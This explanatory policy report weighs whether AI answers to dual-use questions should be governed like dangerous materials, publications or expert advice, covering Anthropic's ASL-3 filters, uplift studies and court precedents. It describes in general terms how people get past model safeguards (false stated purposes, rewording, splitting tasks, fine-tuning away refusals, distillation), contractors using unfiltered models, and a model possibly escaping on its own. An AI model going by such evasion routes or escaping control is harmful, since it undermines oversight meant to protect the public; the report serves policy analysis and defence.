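# AI models that answer dangerous questions: controlled material, publication or consulting expert?

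## What happens when a model answers a dangerous question

A deployed model is an AI model that people outside the company that built it can question, usually through a website, an app or a programming interface. Some of their questions concern pathogens, explosives and other subjects where the knowledge that protects people can also help someone hurt them. Specialists call such knowledge dual-use. The difficulty is older than AI, and the World Health Organization (WHO) says in *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) that many researchers may not fully recognise when their own work could also be used for harm.

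People who want to govern a model's answers have mostly reasoned by analogy, comparing the model to a dangerous material, the answer to a publication, or the company to a consulting expert. Each comparison brings its own rules about who must take care and what counts as failing to do so.

Consider three questions that a user might type about the same dangerous virus:

- (a) How does the disease spread from one person to another?
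- (b) Can you summarise the laboratory methods that researchers have published for this virus?
- (c) I tried to grow this virus and it did not work. Can you help me find out why?

A nurse or a worried parent might ask question (a). In question (b), the user wants the model to gather and organize material that is available in university libraries. In question (c), the user describes a failed experiment and wants advice specific to that failure. All three questions are dual-use to some degree, and a vaccine researcher could ask any of them in good faith.

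### The path of a request

When the user sends question (c) to a commercial chatbot, the message goes to computers run by the provider, the company that operates the model. The provider can see, filter or refuse requests. The model consists of weights, which are numbers set during training, and anyone with a copy of them can run it. The weights stay on the provider's computers, and the user receives only text.

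Before the model responds, the provider can pass the user's message through an input filter, usually a separate machine-learning model called a classifier that scores text for signs of a forbidden subject. If the score is too high, the provider blocks the request and the user sees a refusal. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explained in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) that its classifiers check both questions and answers in real time and block only "a narrow class of potentially harmful information". The narrowness matters because a filter that blocked every mention of a virus would also block question (a).

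If the message gets through, the model composes an answer. Developers train models to refuse some requests, partly by having people rate sample answers and partly by training on known tricks for getting around refusals. A model can also redirect the user, for example by offering general information about the disease instead of troubleshooting the experiment. This kind of refusal is a learned tendency that no line of code guarantees, so unusual phrasing can get past it.

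An output filter then checks the answer. In an October 2024 plan still on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) describes a classifier that updates its score with each new fragment of text. The provider can therefore stop an answer partway, and ordinary users do not have to wait for the filter to check the whole reply.

The last control point comes after the user has read the answer. The provider keeps a log, and slower, more expensive classifiers can search it for things a split-second check would miss. Under the 2024 plan, a cheap model would scan the traffic and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one, and human reviewers would handle the cases that call for judgment. The provider can use the log to ban the user or fix a filter that someone has learned to evade.

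Providers can also set conditions before any message arrives. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, allows exemptions from the filters for trusted users, so a vetted virologist might get an answer to question (c) that a stranger would not. The bluntest control is to withhold the model altogether. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that its safety measures could keep pace with development.

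None of these controls is reliable alone. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from over 100 experts, describes researchers who got past filters by claiming a legitimate purpose or changing their terms. Others split a forbidden task into steps that each looked innocent. One crowdsourced effort collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Developers respond by combining several controls, so that a request that gets past one may still be stopped by the next. But strict enforcement can shut out people doing legitimate safety research.

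A provider's log of requests matters as much as its filters. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) reports Meta's figure that its Muse Spark model refuses 98% of bioweapons requests. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, a person who tried 35 wordings would have about an even chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts are not independent, and a skilled attacker would probably need fewer. But a provider can see a string of refused bioweapons requests from one account and act on it. The same paper describes safeguards at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, so more than one company has controls of this general kind.

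### Models with no provider in between

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. The user runs it on a private computer, so question (c) never reaches the developer's filters or staff, and there is no account to ban.

Once a model's weights are released, the remaining protections are its training to refuse and any gaps in knowledge that the developer left on purpose. Users can undo the refusal training by training the model further on harmful examples. Gaps in knowledge are harder to undo. Bengio and colleagues cite work in which removing harmful material from the training data resisted such tampering ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards, though it may also remove some useful abilities. Hosting sites can deter casual users by taking a model down, but release is irreversible because copies stay in circulation.

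Open-weight models limit every proposal that places duties on providers. Bengio and colleagues report an estimate that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones. If that holds, answers that only a provider's model can give today may fairly soon be available from a model anyone can download for free. A company that hosts an open-weight model for customers becomes their provider and regains the control points, but a determined user can run the model without a provider. It is also unclear who should be responsible for harm when someone other than the developer has modified the model.

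### What an answer can add

How much a model's answer to a dangerous question matters depends on uplift, which is how much better a person does at a task with the model than with other available sources. Researchers measure uplift by comparing the performance of a group that has access to a model with that of a group that typically has only the internet.

The result depends on what the comparison group is allowed to use. In the first version of its scaling policy, Anthropic (2023) measured risk against search engines and textbooks and left other companies' language models out of the baseline. It reasoned that a dangerous model of its own would not be acceptable just because a rival had one too. One common approach to open-weight releases includes existing models in the baseline and measures only the risk a new release adds. Each release may then appear to add little risk, even as the total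 grows.

Laboratory work also calls for tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn through practice or from a mentor and find hard to put in writing. Anthropic uses the term for both an eye for the subtle visual cues that show how a reaction is going and the parts of a protocol that nobody wrote down. An experienced colleague can state an unwritten step when asked, and a model that has picked it up from scattered sources could do the same. An eye for visual cues seems harder to pass on in text, although some models can now give real-time advice from a user's video. Of the three example questions, only (c) clearly asks for tacit knowledge.

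Bengio and colleagues conclude that current AI models can give detailed information relevant to developing biological and chemical weapons, including instructions and help troubleshooting laboratory procedures. Such information is already on the internet, but a model lets novices find it faster and adapt it to their situation. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, outperformed 94% of the experts on one test of troubleshooting virology protocols, and its successors are stronger. Several major developers added safeguards to their 2025 releases because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help a novice build a biological or chemical weapon.

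*BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for how models refuse risky biology requests, points to a gap between how models score on written tests and what people achieve in a real laboratory, and trials with human participants have given mixed results. Even with a model's answers, a novice must obtain equipment and regulated materials and carry out complex procedures by hand. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026), a survey otherwise very optimistic about automated research, ranks human scientists ahead of AI in "tacit experimental understanding".

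### Biosafety, biosecurity and the gap between them

Laboratories that handle dangerous organisms already take biosafety precautions to guard against accidents, such as a researcher catching the disease under study, and biosecurity precautions to guard against theft and deliberate misuse. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) makes much the same distinction between accidental harm from legitimate research and the deliberate or unauthorised creation, acquisition or release of harmful agents.

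US laboratories use four biosafety levels. Level 1 is for organisms that rarely make healthy adults ill and level 4 is for the deadliest, and each step up adds training, equipment and physical barriers. Anthropic modelled its AI safety levels "loosely" on this scheme in 2023, with stricter precautions for models with more dangerous capabilities. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research centre, credits the company with the first framework of this kind and counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose a five-tier scale for pathogen data, ranked by how much each type could contribute to dangerous capabilities in a model trained on it.

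The AI levels never matched the laboratory levels exactly. A level 4 laboratory handles pathogens that people have already studied, whereas Anthropic's upper levels referred to systems nobody had yet built. The company acknowledged this at the outset and compared the exercise to building an aeroplane in flight. By 2026 Anthropic had found fixed lists of controls for future models "overly rigid". It now uses the levels to describe the protections on existing models. The ASL-3 safeguards, for example, include the filters described above.

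In 2023 Anthropic divided the dangers into containment risks and deployment risks. Containment risks come from merely possessing a powerful model, which might be stolen or escape by itself, just as a vial might be stolen from a laboratory or its contents might leak. Deployment risks come from people using the model, including members of the public who ask it questions. Laboratories have no close equivalent, because they do not take requests from the public.

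When a provider answers question (c), the service has worked and a customer has used it, with no escape or theft. If the user then makes or releases a dangerous agent, that act is plainly a biosecurity matter. The traditional categories are much less useful for assessing the provider's role in answering the question.

WHO's approach comes closer. *WHO Framework sets out to mitigate risks and unlock benefits*, a news item from the Society of Chemical Industry, lists three pillars of WHO's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022): biosafety, laboratory biosecurity and the oversight of dual-use research. This oversight covers knowledge as well as organisms, but it is built around research projects, which scientists propose, institutions review and journals publish. None of them is involved when a model answers a stranger's question in seconds.

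### The precedents

On the material view, a capable model should be governed like a dangerous substance. Laws on pathogens and explosives control who may hold the substance, how they store it and who they may pass it to. The duty falls on holders, who often need a licence or registration before they start. They breach it by failing to control the substance, for example by leaving a store unlocked or transferring the substance to someone without clearance, and they can be at fault even if nobody is harmed.

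On the publication view, an answer should be treated like a book or a paper. Governments control little of what is printed before publication. Authors and editors decide what to publish, and in the life sciences their checks are largely voluntary. WHO finds that many journals screen manuscripts for dual-use risks, but they do so inconsistently and without an international standard for weighing risk against benefit. A reader who misuses a published method normally carries the blame. The publisher is in breach only in narrow cases, such as when it prints something in order to help a crime.

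The consultant view focuses on the relationship between an adviser, such as a chemist or an engineer, and a client. The law looks at the advice the adviser gave that client for a particular purpose. The adviser has a duty to take reasonable care, which may include asking what the advice is for. Breach usually means negligence, which is causing harm by failing to take that care. Anthropic lends this comparison some support when it contrasts an advanced model with a website, which cannot help in real time when someone gets stuck in an unfamiliar process. The user who sends question (c) is stuck in this way.

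Courts have added a fourth comparison, the defective product, under which the maker is liable for faults in the chatbot's design or warnings.

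## The view that the model should be controlled like a dangerous material

The law lets people own most dangerous objects, such as kitchen knives, and punishes only their misuse. But governments restrict who may possess a few substances, such as deadly viruses, because a single release could kill thousands of people and punishing the culprit afterwards would not undo the harm. People who hold the material view think the most capable AI models should be restricted in the same way.

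In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an American with ties to white supremacist groups, ordered plague bacteria by mail from a supplier of laboratory cultures. Owning the bacteria was legal, so prosecutors charged him with fraud over false statements in his order. In 1996 Congress began to regulate transfers of such organisms. After someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and politicians in 2001, Congress extended the rules to possession.

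The case for controlling a model like a dangerous material starts with how bad the worst outcome could be. Anthropic gives two reasons for focusing on biology. First, a virus can spread far beyond its first victims, whereas most weapons have local effects. Second, the difficulty of getting materials used to be a "passive" defence, but cheaper DNA synthesis and standard laboratory kits may have weakened it. If would-be attackers can get the materials, lack of knowledge becomes a more important barrier, and a model can supply knowledge.

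Anthropic tested this by giving people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, which biodefence experts graded. People using Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored much higher than people who had only the internet, and their plans had substantially fewer critical failures. Someone with a written plan would still have much to do before having a weapon. In a 2024 laboratory trial with eight participants and fairly basic protocols, Anthropic saw no sign that access to Claude helped, although even the internet-only group did surprisingly well.

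Supporters of strict control answer that waiting for better evidence is also risky. In *Beyond the Binary*, a report from a Brussels think tank, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue that the absence of a catastrophe so far does not show that open-weight models are safe. By the time clear evidence of harm appears, the model responsible may already be on thousands of private computers.

### The Select Agent rules

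The US Select Agent rules show what full control of a dangerous material involves. The health and agriculture departments administer them jointly, and the rules work in steps.

The starting point is a list of roughly 60 viruses, bacteria, toxins and other agents. When officials decide what to list, they consider how badly an agent harms people, how easily it spreads and whether treatments or vaccines exist. They must review the list at least every two years.

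A laboratory must register with the government before it can hold a listed agent. It must say which agents it will keep, where it will keep them, what work it will do and who will handle them. It must also appoint an official responsible for compliance. Federal inspectors visit the laboratory, and its registration lasts at most three years. The FBI checks everyone who will have access, and the law bars some people, including fugitives and anyone convicted of a serious crime.

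The laboratory must also write a security plan for its site, train its staff and hold regular drills. It keeps an inventory of what is in long-term storage and a record of who has had access. The government must approve each transfer of a sample in advance, and the recipient must be registered too. If an agent goes missing or escapes, the laboratory must report it immediately.

Stricter rules apply to Tier 1, the agents that officials consider most open to deliberate misuse that could cause mass casualties or severe economic damage. Tier 1 includes Ebola virus and the anthrax bacterium. Laboratories must assess a person's suitability before granting access to a Tier 1 agent and keep assessing it afterwards. They also need extra physical barriers and intrusion alarms. One reason for concern about insiders is the FBI's conclusion that an Army scientist with authorised access sent the 2001 anthrax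 letters.

Anyone who knowingly holds a listed agent without registering can go to prison for up to five years, even if nobody comes to harm.

### From the laboratory to the model

Each step has a rough counterpart for AI:

| Select Agent step | Counterpart for a model |
|---|---|
| List of agents | A capability test that picks out models able to give serious help with a weapon |
| Registration | Obligations on the developer once a model passes the test, such as notifying a regulator and accepting inspections |
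| Vetting of people | Background checks on staff who can reach the weights |
| Security plan | Protection of the weights against hackers and insiders |
| Transfer approval and records | Checks on anyone who receives the weights, and on users who get unfiltered answers |
| Tier 1 | Tighter security and closer vetting for the most capable models |

The list is the hardest step to apply to models. A laboratory can identify the anthrax bacterium with a genetic test, but nobody can yet identify a model's dangerous abilities by examining its weights, so testers have to give the model tasks and infer what a malicious user could achieve with it. A laboratory also knows that it is about to receive a listed agent, whereas a developer learns what a model can do only during or after training, when it already has the weights. A rule that required registration before possession would therefore have to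 rely on a proxy, such as the amount of computing power the developer plans to use.

### ASL-3: one company's version

Anthropic has gone furthest in putting the material view into practice. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of security and deployment protections.

The trigger was a capability threshold, which Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes as the ability to "significantly assist" people with basic scientific training in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic did not conclude that Claude Opus 4 had reached it. But the model did clearly better than its predecessor on several weapons-related tests, and some outside testers reported that its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested before. Anthropic could no longer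 rule out that the model needed the protections, so it applied them as a precaution. It added that such tests take longer to interpret as models approach the threshold.

The security half treats the weights as the dangerous object. It requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", because a thief could run the model elsewhere without filters or monitoring. Anthropic says it has more than 100 security controls. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission is temporary.

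Anthropic also restricts how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. A large model's weights are a very large file, so a slow connection gives security staff more time to notice a theft before it is complete. At one megabyte per second, for example, copying a terabyte would take more than eleven days.

This half of ASL-3 is meant to stop criminal gangs, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and ordinary insiders. It is not meant to stop a state that targets Anthropic specifically, or an employee who already has access to the systems that handle the weights. Anthropic excluded all such sophisticated insiders in the month it activated ASL-3. It reasoned that the weapons danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a flaw in the filters than from theft. The Tier 1 rules take nearly the opposite approach, because they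 guard against one trusted scientist with one flask.

The deployment half requires the model to withstand persistent attempts at misuse by people who use it through Anthropic's own service. Anthropic must work out how attackers might proceed, build several layers of defence, hire people to attack them and fix any weakness promptly. The same standard applies when another company hosts the model. Vetted organisations can get exemptions from some filters.

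At first the filters covered only biological weapons, and Anthropic did not design them to withhold single facts that anyone can look up. Experts had advised the company that a model would help most by repeatedly assisting with a long process that is prone to failure. Of the three questions at the start of this report, (c) comes closest to that description. Determined users can sometimes evade filters, so Anthropic pays outsiders to find and report methods that get past them on many questions.

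### The policy in late 2026

In version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic says it will "maintain or improve on" the ASL-3 protections for models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons. If a model could help a well-funded team create new ones, the company plans to apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses. Version 3.4 took effect in July and was still the newest version listed when Anthropic last updated its policy page on 2 December 2026.

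The promise behind these plans has weakened. Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its rivals did. Since February 2026 the policy has separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following those recommendations alone. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. GovAI thought it better to admit such constraints than to keep commitments that a company would not follow, but it worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

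Anthropic has also changed its threshold for new weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic believes that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judges that it falls short of the revised threshold. It says this judgment is much less clear than it was for earlier models. There may be good reasons for the new wording, but a laboratory that handles dangerous agents cannot rewrite the list of agents that governs it.

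The same article describes a long lapse in the deployment safeguards, which Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the biological filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test Claude's answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. An internal setting had switched off the blocking and logging of suspicious traffic. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, often without screening that could stop even the less skilled attackers ASL-3 is meant to stop.

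Anthropic later searched the old transcripts with another model, which flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is more reassuring about the outcome than about the controls, and Anthropic said the discovery made it more likely that there were other failures it didn't know about. Anthropic had breached a voluntary policy, and the public learned of the breach from the company's own report. A registered laboratory that let unapproved people handle a listed agent would be breaking federal law and could lose its registration.

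### Grading the training data

Protecting a model's weights doesn't stop it from learning dangerous things, so some researchers would also control its training data. Bloomfield and colleagues proposed a five-tier scale for pathogen data, from Biosecurity Data Level 0 to Level 4, modeled on the biosafety levels for laboratories. Level 0 covers the great majority of biological data, which would stay open to everyone. Levels 1 to 3 cover virus data of increasing concern, from general features that many viruses share to traits that matter for human infection, such as how easily a virus spreads. Level 4 covers the most sensitive results, such as experiments that link particular changes to a more dangerous human virus. Restrictions would increase with the level, from user registration to secure computing systems that approved researchers can use but cannot copy data from.

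RAND, a US research organisation, published a similar idea in August 2026 as one of nine measures against biological attacks that use AI. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) quotes RAND's lead author, Steph Guerra, supporting "tiered systems of access" that would let legitimate scientists use the riskiest datasets. Guerra is more concerned about open data from universities than about company data, because companies already keep much of theirs private. However, restrictions on public data could slow research into cures.

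The comparison with a dangerous material fits data better than it fits answers, at least when the data are new. A laboratory that has just measured something dangerous may hold the only copy of the results and can decide who receives it. It can no longer control results that have been on public servers for years.

Grading data would also affect some models much more than others. Specialised biological models learn from the genetic sequences and laboratory measurements that the scale grades, while a chatbot learns mostly from text, including papers, textbooks and online discussions. Restricting new virus measurements might make it harder to build a model that designs viruses, but would probably have little effect on a chatbot's answer to question (c).

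### Strict liability for dangerous activities

Licences and inspections need a regulator, but the material view also fits a rule that courts can apply after harm has occurred. Under strict liability, anyone who carries on an abnormally dangerous activity must pay for the harm it causes, even if they took every reasonable precaution. Blasting and storing explosives are the standard examples.

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law, sets two conditions for the rule. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. The rule gives companies a reason to look for precautions that a court would never have thought to demand, and to consider whether the activity is worth doing at all.

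Strict liability can sometimes cover harm that a criminal causes, as it must if it is to apply to the misuse of AI. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), thieves broke into an explosives storage site in Alaska and blew it up to hide what they had taken. The state's supreme court held the companies responsible for the site strictly liable for the damage, because the risk of thieves setting off explosives was part of what made storing them dangerous. Courts outside Alaska do not have to follow the decision, but it is the closest precedent for holding a developer liable when its model helps an attacker.

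Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues for extending this rule to AI in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He reasons that training and deploying the most advanced systems leaves a serious risk even when a developer is careful, because nobody knows how to make them reliably safe. Negligence law is poorly suited to this problem because a case usually depends on whether the developer skipped a specific precaution, and a court is unlikely to ask whether the company should have built the model at all. Bryan Choi, another legal scholar, would also start with strict liability, but as part of an argument about professional standards.

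Weil adds that the worst disasters would cost more than any company or insurer could pay. He would therefore charge developers for the risk in advance, through punitive damages in smaller cases. Suppose that releasing a model carries a 1% chance of a $10 million accident and a 1-in-100,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe. The catastrophe adds $100 million to the expected harm, but nobody could collect the money afterwards. If the smaller accident happened, a court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that the developer had risked. These would need to be about $10 billion, because the developer would have only a 1% chance of paying them. Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance.

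In this invented example, the punitive damages are a thousand times the compensation. The US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards significantly above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. Courts would also have to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened. Weil's scheme probably needs legislation to work in full, but a court could adopt the basic strict liability rule without it.

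The basic rule has its own difficulty with common usage. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. A court could easily treat chatbots as common even though only a handful of companies train such systems. The *Restatement* treats electric power lines as common even where a single company runs them, because they reach almost every home. Supporters of strict liability would have a stronger argument about a model that a company had tested and found capable of serious help with weapons, since few people carry on that activity or are connected to it.

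### How knowledge differs from a substance

The main objection to the material view is that knowledge does not behave like a material. A person who teaches others a method still knows it, whereas a laboratory that gives away its last vial has none left. Pathogens are a partial exception among materials because a few cells can grow into billions, but growing them takes equipment and skill, while copying a text takes a few seconds.

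An AI provider cannot keep an inventory of dangerous information the way a laboratory can count its vials and notice when one is missing. The provider can log the answers its model gives, but it has no way to track what users remember, save or send to someone else.

The Select Agent rules mostly don't regulate knowledge. They cover genetic material that could produce certain listed viruses, but not the written sequence of the same genes. In October 2005 the government added the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus to the list, which meant labs had to keep it secured. That same month, scientific journals openly published research describing the virus and how scientists had rebuilt it.

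Dangerous knowledge in a model is also mixed with harmless knowledge. A laboratory can keep anthrax in one locked freezer and leave the rest of the building open, but a model has no separate compartment for virology. The same weights help a student with homework and a doctor with a diagnosis, so a government that locked up the weights would block those uses too.

Filters are meant to separate dangerous answers from legitimate ones, but the line has been hard to draw. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% because they were catching too many legitimate requests. Anthropic kept its bar on dual-use work such as virology and toxicology, so some people who study how to stop outbreaks still have their requests blocked. Under the Select Agent rules, by contrast, the burden falls mainly on laboratories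 that hold a listed agent.

Open-weight models are the hardest to control because nobody can recall them. Users can deliberately tamper with the safeguards, and Özcan and colleagues point out that even well-meaning users can weaken them by accident when they train a model for a new purpose. Licence terms offer little protection. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but people allegedly used them for Chinese military purposes. A registration scheme depends on knowing who holds the model, and nobody could find everyone who has downloaded a popular one.

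### What guarding the weights can achieve

Defenders of the material view can concede most of this and still argue that the weights are worth guarding. Until a developer releases them, the weights of a leading model sit in a small number of data centres. They are expensive to produce and slow to copy through a restricted connection, and a company can record everyone who accesses them. In these respects, weights are much more like a dangerous material than answers are.

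This reply also gives regulators a natural point to intervene. Publishing the weights is like transferring a pathogen to everyone at once, so a government could require approval beforehand, as it does for pathogens. Özcan and colleagues propose something close to this, in which how openly a model can be released depends on how safe its developer has shown it to be. At present, one company can publish a model with minimal testing even if another would have considered it too dangerous.

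Guarding the weights has no effect on models that are already public, and for the rest it may only delay public access to similar capabilities. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, and Bengio and colleagues more recently put the gap at under a year. A delay of several months is still useful if governments use it to work on vaccines or on screening orders for synthetic DNA. But a rule that binds developers in one country cannot prevent developers in another from releasing a model.

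An attacker can also copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. In a distillation attack, the attacker collects a large number of the model's answers and uses them to train another model. Anthropic lists this as a concern for its more capable models. Pathogens have no real equivalent, because nobody can recreate a virus by asking a laboratory questions about it.

Above all, securing the weights does not determine what the model should tell authorized users. In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an access key and were using models outside their assigned work. The Next Web reports that one of the models was Mythos Preview, among the company's most capable, which was exposed for roughly two weeks without its biological filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of the tip. Nobody had taken the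 weights, but during those two weeks the contractors could have asked the model question (c) without a filter blocking the answer.

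## The view that an answer is a publication

Since long before AI, free societies have mostly let people choose what to learn from libraries and bookshops. A university library holds textbooks on microbiology, toxicology and the chemistry of explosives, and visitors can read them without giving a reason. People who hold the publication view would treat a model's answers the same way.

One argument for allowing dangerous information to be published is that nearly all of its readers mean no harm. Nurses, farmers and firefighters need to know how diseases spread or what makes chemicals explode, and a rule that kept this knowledge from a rare attacker would keep it from them too. There is also good reason to distrust censors. An official who can ban dangerous information may be tempted to ban embarrassing information, such as a report that a government laboratory is unsafe, and the public cannot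 easily check a decision about a text it is not allowed to read.

Readers also have rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and of the press. Because the Americans who wanted to read the material had rights under it, the Court did not consider whether the foreign senders did. This matters for AI because a model's users have rights even though the model does not.

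### The mushroom guide

In 1988 two mushroom enthusiasts used *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher, Putnam, which had bought finished copies from a British company and had neither written nor edited the text. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied California law and ruled against them in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991).

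The readers argued that the book was a defective product, like a car with bad brakes, so Putnam should pay even if it had been careful. The judges replied that the paper and print may be a product but the ideas are not. They feared that people would stop sharing ideas if they had to pay for harm that was not their fault. The readers then suggested a narrower rule for books that teach an inherently dangerous activity. The judges did not think anyone could separate those books from others, because ideas are so often tied to action.

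The readers had a stronger argument when they compared the mushroom guide to aeronautical charts. Several courts had treated charts as products in lawsuits over plane crashes, and charts, like the guide, depict nature for people who are doing something dangerous. But the Ninth Circuit considered a chart a technical tool like a compass, which can malfunction and injure its user. It considered the guide more like a book about how to use a compass. The judges added that software might belong with the compass if it fails to produce the result it was designed for.

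They also refused to make publishers check the facts in their books. Requiring a warning label would have had the same effect, since a publisher would need to check the text to know what to warn about.

This reasoning would help a provider whose model gave a wrong answer to question (a), about how a disease spreads. Like the mushroom guide, the answer is an explanation that a reader has to understand and decide whether to trust. But Putnam was passing on other people's words, and a model's answers have no outside author. Also, the mushroom hunters were themselves hurt by false information, whereas the worry with question (c), about the failed attempt to grow a virus, is that correct information will help the reader hurt someone else.

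### The murder manual

In 1993 James Perry murdered a Maryland woman, her eight-year-old son and the boy's nurse. The woman's former husband had hired him. Perry owned *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers, and had followed many of its instructions. The victims' families sued its publisher, Paladin Enterprises, for aiding and abetting the murders.

Paladin wanted a ruling that the First Amendment was a complete defence, so for the purposes of that argument it conceded that it had intended to attract and assist criminals, that it knew they would use the book to plan murders, and that it had helped Perry. The trial judge accepted the defence, but the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that decision in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc* (1997) and sent the case back for trial.

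The appeals judges reasoned that people often commit crimes with words, as when they agree to fix prices or advise others to file false tax returns. The First Amendment protects someone who argues in the abstract that breaking the law is justified, but not someone who teaches a method of murder in order to help murderers.

Paladin's admission of intent made the case much easier. The judges accepted that the First Amendment may sometimes prevent liability when a publisher merely knows, or could foresee, that someone might misuse its information. Otherwise, people who address large and varied audiences could face intolerable legal risks. But the judges thought a jury could have found the necessary intent even without Paladin's concessions. Paladin settled in 1999, so no jury decided that question.

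An ordinary AI provider, by contrast, usually forbids weapons requests and builds filters to stop them, which is evidence that it does not want to help attackers even when a filter fails. A court that followed the Fourth Circuit would probably not hold the provider liable just for knowing in general that some users will misuse its model. WormGPT, a chatbot that its seller advertised to criminals on a hacking forum in 2023, is a closer match for *Hit Man*.

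Congress made a similar distinction in 1999, when it passed a law against teaching people to make explosives or weapons of mass destruction for use in violent crime. The law applies only if the teacher intends the information to serve such a crime or knows that the particular learner plans one. Authors rarely know what a particular reader is planning, but chatbot users often explain why they want an answer.

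### The hydrogen bomb article

Both those lawsuits began after the harm. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), the US District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin blocked an article before publication. *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print Howard Morland's account of how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said the information was already public, and the magazine's editor wanted to show that official secrecy did not keep the country safe. The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts all data on the design of nuclear weapons unless officials have declassified it.

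The government argued that public facts can become dangerous when someone collects and connects them. Judge Robert Warren largely agreed. He found that some of the ideas in Morland's article were not public, and that Morland had needed skill to recognise which public facts were relevant. Warren did not think the article would let anyone build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, but he thought it might give a medium-sized country "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys".

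Warren granted the injunction after weighing the two mistakes he could make. He reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously damage press freedom but could be corrected later, while wrongly allowing publication might help to bring about a nuclear war.

The injunction lasted about six months. MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc*, an entry in a university's reference work on free speech, describes how newspapers published the secret information and the government dropped its case. The magazine ran the article in November 1979. No appeals court ruled on Warren's reasoning.

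This case supports restricting AI answers more than the other two do. When a model answers question (b) by summarising published laboratory methods, it selects and connects public facts much as Morland did. The user who asks question (c) has hit a blind alley and wants help getting past it. On Warren's reasoning, such answers could be dangerous even if every fact in them were in a library. However, California's 2025 law on advanced models makes an exception for information that is already public.

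However, Warren relied heavily on the fact that Congress had passed a specific law, the Atomic Energy Act. That law would probably also cover a model's explanation of how to design a nuclear weapon, but the United States has no equivalent law for biology. The Federation of American Scientists, which urged the two sides to settle out of court, suggested even then that genetic engineering might one day produce knowledge that should not be published.

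The First Amendment limits governments and courts, so a private company can still refuse to answer any question. The constitutional problem arises when a government orders the refusal.

### One decision for every reader

The publication view allows some control over misuse, mainly through review before release. An author or editor considers whether a text is too dangerous to print, perhaps with advice from outside experts, and then publishes it, changes it or holds it back. The decision is the same for every reader, and nobody checks after publication who is reading the text or why.

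The best-known test of this approach began in 2011. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered H5N1 bird flu viruses so that they could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 rarely infected people, but more than half of those known to have caught it had died. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

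In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals print the general findings but leave out details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The advice was not binding. The editors were willing to consider it if the government could get the missing details to scientists who needed them, such as those tracking bird flu in Asia.

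Nobody found a workable way to do this. Someone would have had to decide who qualified, and a document sent to many laboratories might easily have leaked. In February 2012, experts at a WHO meeting concluded that it would be better to publish both papers in full after a delay.

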